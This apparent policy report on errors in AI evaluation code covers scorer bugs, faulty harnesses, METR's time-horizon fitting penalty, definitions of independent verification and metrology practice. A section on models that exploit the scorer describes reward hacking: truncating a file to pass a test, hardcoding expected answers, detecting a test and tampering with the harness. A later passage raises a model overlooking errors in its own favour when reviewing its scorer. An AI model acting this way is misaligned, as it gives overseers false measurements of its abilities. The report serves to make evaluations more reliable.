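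Earlier work points to similar problems. Yao and colleagues cite a manual audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, in which one agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after the auditors excluded fixes that passed only because the tests were weak or the solution had leaked. They also cite research showing that flaws in task setup or scoring can cause errors of up to 100% in measurements of an agent's performance, though this is a worst case and not a guide to the typical benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors from the UK's AI institute, addresses such flaws.

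Careful evaluators have these problems too. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, revised its set of 170 tasks in early 2026. It removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, which together made up nearly a third of the set. METR generally did so because a task's description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring function had errors. It doesn't say how many tasks had each problem.

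### Failures recorded as successes

The software around the scorer can also corrupt a result. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a 3,700-line harness they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part was written in Python and another in Go, and a default setting in one masked the verdict that the other had calculated. As a result, the harness recorded every failed script as a success.

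The developers had tested the individual parts and the connections between them, and had looked at the output, but they found the bug only when they examined the database in detail. The bug could only raise scores, but Gilda and Gilda don't report by how much. They also describe a false alarm. Scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, and they suspected the harness, but the cause was that the model under test kept choosing the same component for its solutions. SciCode's scores had also stopped rising, in that case because of the benchmark, so a plateau is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show what caused it.

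Software library versions can change a score. When Hu and colleagues graded SciCode solutions, some failed only because of incompatible versions of NumPy and SciPy, two widely used numerical libraries. They graded each solution in two environments and accepted it if it passed in either. As a result, 7 to 9 more of the 287 steps passed for each model, which raised its score by about three percentage points. These steps were nearly the same for every model, so the problem had lowered all the scores without changing the ranking much.

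### Different scores without a bug

Two sound harnesses can also disagree. Xue, Rout and colleagues (*dQwen3.5*, 2026) developed a family of diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks in a text and don't have to write from left to right. To check their harness, they tested four existing diffusion models and compared the results with 18 scores published by those models' developers. The median gap was about two percentage points. Twelve of the new scores were lower, five were higher and one was practically identical.

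Two gaps were much larger, at about 13 points each. Dream-7B's published score on the programming benchmark HumanEval was 57.9%, but Xue and colleagues got 44.5%. Its developers had generated the model's output with some randomness and cleaned it up with a separate program before testing it. Dream-Coder-7B scored 75.9% on another programming benchmark, MBPP, when its developers tested it on 378 problems, and 62.4% when Xue and colleagues tested it on 500.

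Both scores in each of these pairs can be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat a difference between scores from the two methods as a difference in ability. Smaller choices also affect scores. When Xue and colleagues changed only the markers around the code in the MBPP prompt, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 6.2.

This makes small bugs hard to spot from the outside. In the invented case of the 200 hacking tasks, two percentage points are four tasks, more than enough to move the model across the 50% threshold. But a gap of that size is normal between two sound harnesses, so it wouldn't be evidence of a bug.

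### Models that exploit the scorer

The model that truncated the compressed file satisfied the test without doing the work, which evaluators call reward hacking. Cheating raises a model's score when evaluators don't notice it. CAISI has also reported that models cheated in its tests of AI agents, both by finding answers they weren't supposed to have and by exploiting gaps in the scoring.

The auditing system of Yao and colleagues looks for several forms of cheating. A program may contain the expected answers instead of calculating them, treat the tested inputs as special cases, detect that it is running in a test, or tamper with the harness. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff all flag suspicious attempts. Several people then review these attempts and decide whether to change the score. Reviewers can also introduce errors,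 for example by mistaking an unusual but legitimate solution for cheating.

Unlike an ordinary bug, reward hacking depends on the model. A weak test does no harm unless a model finds the gap in it. A scorer that gave correct results for last year's models can therefore give wrong ones for a more capable model, even if the scorer's code hasn't changed.

### A penalty in METR's curve fitting

The best-documented error in statistical analysis concerns METR's time horizon, one of the most closely followed measures of AI progress. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

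METR gives each model a set of tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. In the formula, *t* is the time a human needs for the task:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

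Here *p* is the predicted chance of success. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The code estimates *h* and β separately for each model.

To choose *h* and β, the code should look for the values that make the observed results most likely. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood:

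log-likelihood = Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

The sum runs over all tasks, and *S* is the share of attempts that the model passed on a task. The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family. Sixteen similar tasks therefore count as much as four unrelated ones.

Until 3 March 2026 the code maximised something else. As METR explains, it included an extra term that penalised steep curves:

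*C* × log-likelihood − β², with *C* = 10

Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it deliberately to stop a model from fitting random noise, but METR considers it a mistake in this case. Because the penalty grows with β, it made the curve flatter and the fit to the data slightly worse.

Flattening the curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers a weak model's. Suppose the data firmly establish that a strong model succeeds 70% of the time on four-hour tasks. A curve through that point with β = 0.7 falls to 50% at 13.4 hours, while a flatter curve with β = 0.6 doesn't reach 50% until 16.4 hours. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so the data instead establish a point where success is already below 50%. A flatter curve through that point crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

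METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five. Setting *p* to 0.8 in the curve gives:

80% horizon = *h*(1/4)^(1/β)

With *h* = 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.8 gives about 2.1 hours. A flatter curve therefore shortens the 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon stays the same. According to METR, the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons for all models.

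The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR kept the penalty in the code but raised *C* from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

### How long the mistake stood

METR recorded the correction in one line of its public update log. Alexander Barry analysed the effects in a longer note that METR published on 20 March. It is unclear from either document who found the mistake or whether they worked at METR. METR had used the faulty method since the original paper, so the mistake went uncorrected for almost a year. During that time METR published horizons for o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and many other models.

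Kwa and colleagues linked to the code that reproduces their figures, which was public throughout, and METR also publishes its raw data. That code must have contained the penalty, so anyone could have found it there. It would have been harder to find from the paper's main text alone, because the formula there has no penalty. The main text mentions regularisation only to report that the growth trend was not sensitive to it.

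Outsiders did use the data. Barry's note mentions Gus Hamilton, who fitted a different kind of curve to it. Public code didn't lead to a quick discovery, but it let others check the explanation afterwards.

The claim about the trend may well have been correct when Kwa and colleagues made it. The best model in their paper had a 50% horizon of about an hour, well inside the range of the tasks. By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks, and few tasks were long enough to show where the models' success rate fell to 50%. The fitted curve then depended much more on assumptions, including the penalty. A check on the analysis code from March 2025 would have needed repeating as the models improved.

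METR's error bars couldn't reveal the problem either. The code calculates them by refitting the curve to many random samples of the tasks and attempts. Every fit included the same penalty, so the whole range shifted with the estimate.

The penalty also made progress look slightly faster than it was, because it raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. A 20% cut means the old figure was 25% too high. In early 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the largest overstatement equaled about six weeks of progress.

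### The mistake beside METR's other uncertainties

A 20% error sounds serious, but other uncertainties in the same measurement are larger. The table summarises the main ones from METR's analysis.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% lower |
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
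| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |

In January, a METR researcher said they had no idea whether Claude's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). The penalty would have made little difference to a reader who took the error bars seriously, but it could change the outcome of a rule based on the point estimate. If a safeguard were required at a horizon of 12 hours, a model with a reported horizon of 14 hours would need it, but a 20% correction would lower that horizon to 11.2 hours and the model would no longer need the safeguard.

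The analysis also shows that code can produce odd scores even when it works as intended. Barry altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This is strictly better performance, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the code can only account for the failures by flattening the curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. A harness fault that made a strong model fail some easy tasks could therefore raise its 50% horizon rather than lower it.

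In early 2026, METR moved from Vivaria, a harness it had developed itself, to Inspect. To measure the effect, it calculated 50% horizons for five models on the original tasks with both harnesses.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
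| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

All five differences are well within METR's error bars, and each is partly due to chance. But GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly better on the tasks with Vivaria, and METR suspects that they responded better to Vivaria's scaffold and prompts. On the revised set of tasks, the three models that METR ran in both harnesses had almost the same horizons in each. METR concludes that the new harness explains only a small part of the difference between its old and new estimates. The new tasks had a larger effect. With both changes, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

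METR ran this comparison before it corrected the penalty. Both sets of results went through the same curve fitting, so even perfect agreement between Vivaria and Inspect would not have exposed the mistake.

### Why these cases give no error rate

These are all errors that someone found, so they can't show how common errors are. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many evaluations were checked equally carefully, including those found to be sound. Researchers who check a scorer and find nothing wrong have little reason to publish a paper.

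How people looked for errors also affects which kinds they found. Hu and colleagues investigated SciCode because its scores looked suspiciously low and, as one would expect, most of the defects they found lowered scores. Yao and colleagues examined only passing submissions, so they could find only errors that raised scores. Neither result shows whether errors more often raise or lower scores in general.

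Yao and colleagues' system refuted 34.4% of accepted submissions on five programming benchmarks. This figure comes closest to an error rate because it rests on thousands of attempts, but it doesn't measure the share of evaluations with faulty code, since one weak test can let many incorrect submissions pass.

None of these cases involves a test that a developer ran internally to decide which safeguards a model needed. Outsiders usually can't read the code for such tests, so they would have found few errors even if it had many. These tests might be more reliable than public benchmarks because more depends on their results, or less reliable because fewer people use them and can notice a fault.

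A random sample of evaluations, each checked to the same standard, would give an estimate of how common errors are. If inspectors checked 20 evaluations and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, they would have to check 59 without finding any. They would also have to record the size of each error, since otherwise a rounding slip would count the same as a scorer that marks 30% of the answers in its own key as wrong.

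## What counts as independent verification

Before inspectors could measure how often evaluation code fails, they would have to agree on what checking it means. Measurement science and software engineering already define verification, and most of their definitions apply well to AI evaluation. These definitions don't require the checker to be an outsider, so independence needs its own definition.

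### Verification and validation

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the common dictionary of measurement science maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines verification as the "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements" (*2.44 verification*). For evaluation code, those requirements are the evaluation protocol. If the protocol counts a hacking task as solved when the model submits the flag, verifying the code means producing evidence that it does the same.

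JCGM's *2.45 validation* defines validation as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. A procedure that works perfectly in water may still be unsuitable for serum. Similarly, code that scores 200 hacking tasks correctly is a poor guide to the danger of real attacks if the tasks are much easier than real targets.

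The engineering association IEEE draws a similar distinction in its standard 1012. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) describes verification as "building the software correctly" and validation as providing evidence that the software solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. The current edition, IEEE (2025), also covers hardware and whole systems, and its checks still cover both whether a product conforms to its requirements and whether it suits its intended use.

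JCGM and IEEE relate verification and validation differently. For JCGM, validation is verification with an extra condition, so an evaluation with faulty code can't be valid. IEEE treats them as two complementary processes. Its 2004 edition also kept an older sense of validation, checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is almost JCGM's definition of verification. DOE's *Validation*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, quotes both senses. If a regulation required "validation" without defining it, a developer might therefore be able to comply by checking only that its code follows its protocol.

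The wording of the protocol also affects what verification can find. Hu and colleagues found 33 wrong reference answers in the SciCode benchmark. A scorer that compares each answer with the reference would pass verification if the protocol specifies that comparison, but fail if the protocol requires accepting every scientifically correct solution. A developer could even write the protocol last, by describing whatever the code happens to do, so that every bug conforms to it. Verification is only useful if the protocol existed before the results and states what a correct answer is.

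### Reproduction, audit and certification

Several other terms often appear in the same discussions. The table applies them to the invented case of the 200 hacking tasks.

| Term | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | The same tasks, code and settings give about 49.5% again |
| Replication | A new set of hacking tasks gives a similar result |
| Audit | The company's claims are accurate or its practices meet a standard |
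| Certification | An outside body states that the evaluation meets specified requirements |
| Accreditation | That outside body is competent and impartial |

The first two definitions follow the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which uses "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for studies that collect their own data. Reimplementation, which uses the original tasks but new code, falls between the two. A successful replication would be reassuring, but a failed one wouldn't show whether the code or the choice of tasks was responsible.

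*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It uses "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. Under this definition, an auditor could verify many of a developer's safety claims without examining the code that scores its evaluations.

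Certification and accreditation have formal definitions in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reproduces in its documentation. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. A company's attestation about its own product is called a declaration. *Certification* reserves that term for a statement by a third party, and *Accreditation* covers statements about the bodies that do the assessing. A certificate is only as informative as its requirements, so if they cover data security and staff training but not scoring, a certified evaluation can still have a broken scorer.

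### What each method can detect

IUPAC, the international chemistry union, defines *verification* in its reference dictionary broadly enough that evidence can come from inspections, alternative calculations or document reviews. Evaluation code can be verified by at least seven methods, which detect different errors.

In a code review, a reviewer reads the code and compares it with the protocol. This is the most direct way to find choices missing from the protocol, such as a default that drops failed items from the total. A statistician who compared METR's curve-fitting code with the formula in its paper could have seen the extra penalty term. Faults in how components interact, like the one in Gilda and Gilda's harness, are harder to spot because each program may look fine by itself. For a benchmark like SciCode, the reviewer also needs to know the subject.

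A known-answer test requires less reading. The tester can replace the model with a script that returns 137 right answers and 63 wrong ones, and check whether the harness reports 68.5%. One task that was certain to fail would have exposed the fault in Gilda and Gilda's harness. Schaeffer and colleagues found the MATH bug this way, using the benchmark's own reference solutions as the known answers. The method also works for statistics. An analyst can simulate many sets of results for a model with a known time horizon of 12 hours and check that the estimates centre on 12 hours.

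Rare errors take many more test inputs to find. If a scorer wrongly rejects a share *q* of correct answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen correct answers expose the problem is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. When *q* is 30%, as it was for MATH's reference solutions, ten answers give a 97% chance of detection. In the invented case, the scorer rejected correct answers to two of the 101 tasks that the model had solved, so *q* is about 2%, and a 95% chance of detection takes about 150 answers. The test answers also have to resemble what models write, because reference solutions may all use their author's notation, and a scorer can handle that notation perfectly but fail on others.

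Rerunning an evaluation won't catch scoring errors that occur on every run, but it can expose a score that depended on a lucky run or that someone made up. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the second, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations to confirm that it ran them as described, and they can detect cherry-picked results.

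It also matters whether the checker runs the model again or only rescores the saved outputs. A model that solves about half of 200 tasks won't solve exactly the same number each time. The standard deviation from chance can be as large as seven tasks, so the checker can't tell from a new run whether the first score was off by two. Rescoring the saved outputs removes this variation, and a conventional scoring program should return the same count every time.

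Reimplementation is much more informative when it uses the saved outputs. The model's answers are then identical, so any disagreement comes from the code or from different readings of the protocol. In the invented case, the two missed tasks would show up as two disagreements, and a person could look at both. A programmer who worked only from the formula in METR's paper would have left out the penalty, and the two sets of horizons would have differed. Statisticians in clinical trials use the same method, which they call double programming. However, two programmers who follow the same protocol will also reproduce its mistakes, so if the answer key is wrong, they will agree on the wrong marks.

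Running an evaluation on a second harness tests the parts outside the model, including prompts, output limits, tools and the handling of dropped connections. METR did this when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect. The results are hard to interpret because sound harnesses also produce different scores, as Xue and colleagues found. A second score is also rarely available. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Readers often cannot determine the cause from the published record, because 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the output limit.

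Reading transcripts shows what the model did. It can reveal cheating, broken tools and refusals, and if the reader also sees the scorer's verdicts, it can reveal solved tasks that the scorer missed. In the invented case, a reader worried that the score was too low could read only the 101 attempts marked unsolved. The reader still has to recognise an unusual solution, which may take an expert. Transcripts can't reveal errors in the final statistics, because those errors arise after the model has finished.

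A machine-checked proof is the strictest method and the narrowest. Engineers write a formal specification for a piece of code and a proof that the code meets it. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. The result holds for every input, whereas a known-answer test covers only the inputs tested. The few lines that calculate the pass rate would be a good candidate. Most of a harness would be a poor one, because it depends on networks and outside software, and because nobody has a formal definition of a correct free-text answer. The specification can also be wrong. If it excludes every item on which the grader failed, the proof will confirm that the code excludes them. Brundage and colleagues include formally verified software only at their highest level of assurance, for tamper-evident records, and consider that level infeasible today.

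The table rates how well each method detects the main types of error. The ratings are based on how the methods work and on the documented cases, not on measured detection rates.

| Method | Scorer bug | Wrong answer key | Weak tests or cheating | Harness fault | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Likely | With a subject expert | Sometimes | Sometimes | Likely |
| Known-answer test | Likely, if large | Only with new answers from experts | If the tester thinks of the trick | Likely | Likely |
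| Re-execution | No | No | No | If intermittent | No |
| Reimplementation | Likely | No | No | If the new code covers the harness | Likely |
| Second harness | If it has its own scorer | No | No | Likely | If it has its own analysis |
| Reading transcripts | Likely | With a subject expert | Likely | Sometimes | No |
| Machine-checked proof | In small parts | No | No | In small parts | In small parts |

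Known-answer tests and transcript reading together cover every type of error except a wrong answer key, and neither requires anyone to rewrite the code. Finding a wrong key requires people who can solve the problems themselves. Re-running the code is the weakest way to find errors in it.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A developer's own staff can use any of these methods. For independent verification and validation, IEEE also requires the organisation that does the work to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. NASA uses the same three criteria for safety-critical and mission-critical software.

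Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in writing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. This helps them notice subtle errors that people close to the work overlook. They should also use their own test and analysis tools. IEEE lets them share some tools with the developer, such as compilers, or simulations that would cost too much to build twice. But they must first test the shared tools for errors that could hide errors in the software under review. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use are exempt.

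Managerial independence means that the checkers decide which parts to examine, how and when. They can also report what they find without the developer's approval. Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

These are matters of degree. IEEE rates five common arrangements, and the table describes each as it might look for AI evaluation code.

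| Arrangement | Who checks the code | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation with its own budget | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
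| Internal | Other staff at the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Staff who work within the development process | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical form of independent verification when a software failure could cause loss of life or major social or financial loss. In the internal form, the checkers have the advantage of already knowing the system. But they may share the assumptions that hid an error from their colleagues, and the development group controls their budget.

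The EU's Code of Practice comes close to IEEE's managerial and financial independence but has no clear counterpart to its technical independence. The European Commission's definition of "independent external" rules out financial, operational and management dependence on the developer. It also requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the developer's control, with contractual safeguards and a suitable policy on conflicts of interest. "Operational dependence" could perhaps include reliance on the developer's software, but it could as easily refer to staff, offices or day-to-day business. An evaluator with no ties to the developer could meet the definition while running the developer's code without reading it.

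The financial condition also leaves open whether an ordinary fee creates dependence. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. A specialist in frontier AI might struggle to stay below that because there are so few developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues also argue that making payment independent of the result isn't enough, because an evaluator may still fear losing future work or access to models. Under IEEE's stricter test, a checker is not financially independent if the developer controls the budget for the check, however small the fee.

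### An outside evaluator on the developer's harness

Suppose a managerially and financially independent firm runs the developer's harness on the 200 tasks in the invented case and gets about 49.5%. This check is useful because it shows that the developer didn't make up the number or pick its best run. But the firm used the developer's scorer, so a solution that the scorer can't recognise will fail again.

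This is independent reproduction, not independent verification of the code. An auditor could truthfully report, in a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", and a regulator could easily take that to mean more than it does. The firm could fix this without writing a new harness by testing the existing one before relying on it, as IEEE's rule on shared tools suggests. If the firm chose its own known-answer tests, ran them on the scorer and checked a sample of the verdicts against the transcripts, its work would count as independent verification of the parts it tested.

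### Two evaluators with one scoring library

Two organisations may write their own harnesses but score the answers with the same library. If they test the same model and their results agree closely, that is good evidence about the harnesses but none about the library. The bug in EleutherAI's MATH scorer and the penalty in METR's curve fitting were both errors in shared components.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared component matters. Let *s* be the chance of a serious error in the library and *u* the chance of one in the rest of each evaluator's code. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* evaluators are wrong is:

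*s* + (1 − *s*)*u*^*n*

With *s* and *u* both at 5%, two evaluators who share the library are both wrong 5.2% of the time, compared with about 1% if each had a separate library with the same error rate. Adding more evaluators who share the library hardly helps, since the chance that all of them are wrong is still 5% with ten. Separate errors would also tend to produce different wrong scores, which someone might notice, whereas a shared error can produce the same wrong score everywhere. The 1% figure understates the risk with separate libraries to the extent that their errors are not independent, since two programmers can mishandle the same awkward input.

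Many developers and outside evaluators use Inspect, so AI evaluations often share components. IEEE's exemption for tools with a long history gives this practice some support, but a long history is weaker evidence when the inputs keep changing. Each new model produces unfamiliar outputs, and IEEE warns that reused software can fail in a new system in ways its past use never revealed.

The two evaluators have therefore verified each other's harnesses but not the scorer they share. A regulator who receives two matching scores needs a list of the components the evaluations shared, and each of those needs its own check. Brundage and colleagues ask for several teams with "no shared dependencies" only at their highest level of assurance. Even then, two evaluations that use the same benchmark share its tasks and usually its answer key.

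### Correct code for the wrong benchmark

Suppose an outside team proves that a program correctly scores every answer on a multiple-choice chemistry test. The developer then uses its model's score to argue that the model couldn't help a novice make a chemical weapon. The team's work fully counts as independent verification, but the evaluation may still be useless for judging that risk, because picking the right option out of four is different from guiding someone through laboratory work.

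This case is a reason not to treat verification of the code as approval of the benchmark. Verification is still useful, since a test of real laboratory guidance would also need a working scorer. But a regulator who can do only one check should check whether the benchmark measures the right thing, because if it doesn't, the accuracy of the scoring is irrelevant.

### Public code that nobody has reviewed

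Publishing code lets outsiders verify it without the developer's permission, but publication alone isn't verification. JCGM's definition requires objective evidence, and code that no one has read provides none. METR's penalty was in public code for almost a year. Heavy use of a public program provides some evidence, because users may notice crashes and absurd scores, but they are much less likely to notice an error that shifts a plausible score by a few points.

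A developer that cites public code as proof that the code was checked should be able to say who examined it, which version they examined, what protocol they checked it against, and what they found. The version matters because a later change can introduce a bug.

### An AI model that checks its own code

If a language model writes a scorer and a second copy of the same model reviews it, a misunderstanding that led the first copy to write a bug may lead the second to approve it, because both learned from the same training data. IEEE identifies this weakness in internal checks, where assumptions shared by the author and the reviewer can hide an error from both. The second copy is still somewhat better than a programmer rereading their own work, because it has no memory of writing the code. A model from another company would probably be a better reviewer, though models trained on much of the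 same text may still share blind spots.

The form of the evidence matters more here than in the other cases. A model's opinion that the code looks correct is only as reliable as the model. If the model instead writes 150 known-answer tests, anyone can run them and inspect the expected answers. The tests that language models wrote for Yao and colleagues have the same advantage. A proof checker will also reject a bad proof regardless of who wrote it. The model may still have failed to test or specify something, so a person or an unrelated system has to look for gaps.

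A review by the model that wrote the evaluation code doesn't count as independent verification by itself, even when an outside organisation runs it, because the review would have managerial and financial independence but not technical independence. If the developer runs the review and decides which files the model sees, the review has none of the three. The case for an outside check is stronger if the model reviewing the scorer is also the model being scored, because it might have a reason to overlook an error in its favour.

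## How metrology checks measurement software

Shoppers rely on supermarket scales whose software they can't inspect, and doctors rely on laboratory blood results even though they rarely see the code behind them. Metrology, the science of measurement, has requirements that must be met before this reliance is reasonable, and many of them apply to AI evaluation code.

A reading should be traceable, which means a chain of comparisons links the instrument to an agreed reference. For example, an inspector checks a scale with test weights, a laboratory has checked those weights against more accurate ones, and the chain ends at a national standard for the kilogram. The laboratory should state its measurement uncertainty, or how far the true value could plausibly lie from the reading. It should also have evidence that its method suits the purpose, and someone outside the laboratory should have confirmed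 the laboratory's competence.

The standard ISO/IEC 17025:2017 makes these expectations requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, describes the standard as the basis for accrediting laboratories internationally.

### Software in an accredited laboratory

NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), from an Australian accreditation body, explains the standard clause by clause. Before a laboratory adopts an established method, it must show that it can achieve the required performance. If it develops its own method, or uses an established one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method and record the requirements, procedure, results and a statement that the method is valid for its intended use. If it later changes a validated method, it must determine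 the effect and, where appropriate, validate the method again. Most AI evaluations would count as laboratory-developed methods. A laboratory that made a change like METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect would have to determine its effect, as METR did.

The standard covers software under "laboratory information management systems", a broad term for any system a laboratory uses to collect, process, record, report or store data. A harness and a scorer would fit that description. The laboratory must validate such a system, including the interfaces within it, before introducing it (*7.11 Control of Data and Information Management*). It must also authorise, document and validate any change before using it, and check calculations and data transfers systematically. Gilda and Gilda's harness had a fault in this kind of interface, where a setting in one program masked another program's verdict.

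These duties fall on the laboratory, whose own staff can validate the software. The clause doesn't require an outsider to read or test the code. Outside scrutiny comes from accreditation and comparisons with other laboratories.

NATA also says that when a laboratory finds that its work didn't meet its own procedures, it must analyse the effect on earlier work and, if necessary, notify customers and recall results. A laboratory that found a bug like the one in EleutherAI's MATH scorer would therefore have to look back at the reports it had already issued.

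A note to the software clause lets laboratories treat commercial off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated if it is "in general use within its designed application range". This is practical, since no laboratory can recheck every program it buys, but wide use is a weak guarantee of accuracy. Excel is one of the most widely used programs, yet McCullough and Heiser (2008) reported in *On the accuracy of statistical procedures in Microsoft Excel 2007* that it failed standard accuracy tests for statistical distributions, random numbers and estimation, as earlier versions had. They advised against using any statistical procedure in Excel until Microsoft documented that the procedure was correct.

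An evaluator might argue that Inspect, though free rather than commercial, deserves similar treatment because many organisations use it. That argument would cover the shared framework at most. *7.11 Control of Data and Information Management* requires laboratories to validate their own configurations and modifications of off-the-shelf software, so a developer would still have to validate the private tasks and scorers it added.

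### Scales, meters and taximeters

The law controls many instruments that determine what people pay, such as shop scales, gas meters and taximeters. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies assess whether these instruments meet the legal requirements. WELMEC, a cooperation between the legal metrology authorities of EU and EFTA countries, publishes advice on how to examine the instruments' software in its Guide 7.2, the *Software Guide* (2026). Manufacturers can comply with the law without following the guide, and WELMEC suggests the 2025 edition as an alternative for 18 months if the new approach causes problems.

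Above all, the guide requires manufacturers to protect everything that affects the reading, including the software, its settings, the measurement data and the result. It must be impossible to change any of these without leaving evidence. After an unauthorised change to the software, the instrument must stop displaying readings and flag its results as invalid. If the rules permit an update without a new inspection, the instrument must record the time of the update and identify the software before and after it.

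How closely an examiner looks at the software depends on the instrument's risk class. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) defines six classes.

| Class | Protection against deliberate changes | What the examiner does | How closely software in use must match the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None in particular | Tests how the instrument works | Same documented functions |
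| B | Against simple tools such as text editors | Also studies the software's documentation and may make spot checks | Same documented functions |
| C | Same as B | Same as B | Identical code for everything that affects legal compliance |
| D | Against sophisticated tools such as debuggers | Same as B | Same as C |
| E | Same as D | Also examines the software in depth, usually from its source code | Same as C |
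| F | Same as D | Same as E | Identical code throughout |

Ordinary instruments are in class C by default, and examiners don't have to read source code below class E. They can also ignore any part of the software that doesn't affect the measurement or legal compliance, such as a clock that a voltmeter displays only for convenience.

An examiner can check a scale's accuracy by putting known weights on it. WELMEC limits its software guides to protection and leaves most functional requirements to specialist groups for each type of instrument. Legal metrology therefore relies on tests of the whole instrument to show that readings are right, and on the software examination to show that nobody can later alter the program without detection.

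AI evaluation needs both kinds of assurance. Known-answer tests can serve as the weights, and a record of exactly which version of the evaluation code produced each score serves as the seal. Without that record, a regulator who accepted a scorer in March would know little about a score from September, because the developer could have edited the scorer in between.

### Testing software with reference data

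Instruments increasingly depend on calculations that an inspector cannot check with a reference weight. Härtig, Müller and colleagues (2015) write in *Online Validation of Metrological Software Using the TraCIM System* that data processing contributes significantly, and sometimes dominantly, to measurement uncertainty, often because of a seemingly trivial problem. Metrologists look for such errors with known-answer tests, using what EURAMET's *Validation of software development and analysis tools using TraCIM* calls "reference pairs", each consisting of a dataset and its correct result.

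Since 1997, NIST has offered datasets paired with certified values for checking statistical software. *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* describes 58 datasets that cover simple summaries, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. Users run their own software on a dataset and compare the output with the certified value. For linear methods, NIST calculated these values with 500 digits at every step so that rounding couldn't affect the answer. For nonlinear regression, it confirmed each value with at least two algorithms and software packages.

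One of the easiest datasets, NIST's *NumAcc1*, has only three numbers: 10,000,001, 10,000,002 and 10,000,003. The mean is exactly 10,000,002 and the standard deviation is exactly 1. An old formula for the standard deviation adds up the squares of the data and subtracts the number of observations times the square of the mean:

300,000,120,000,014 − 300,000,120,000,012 = 2

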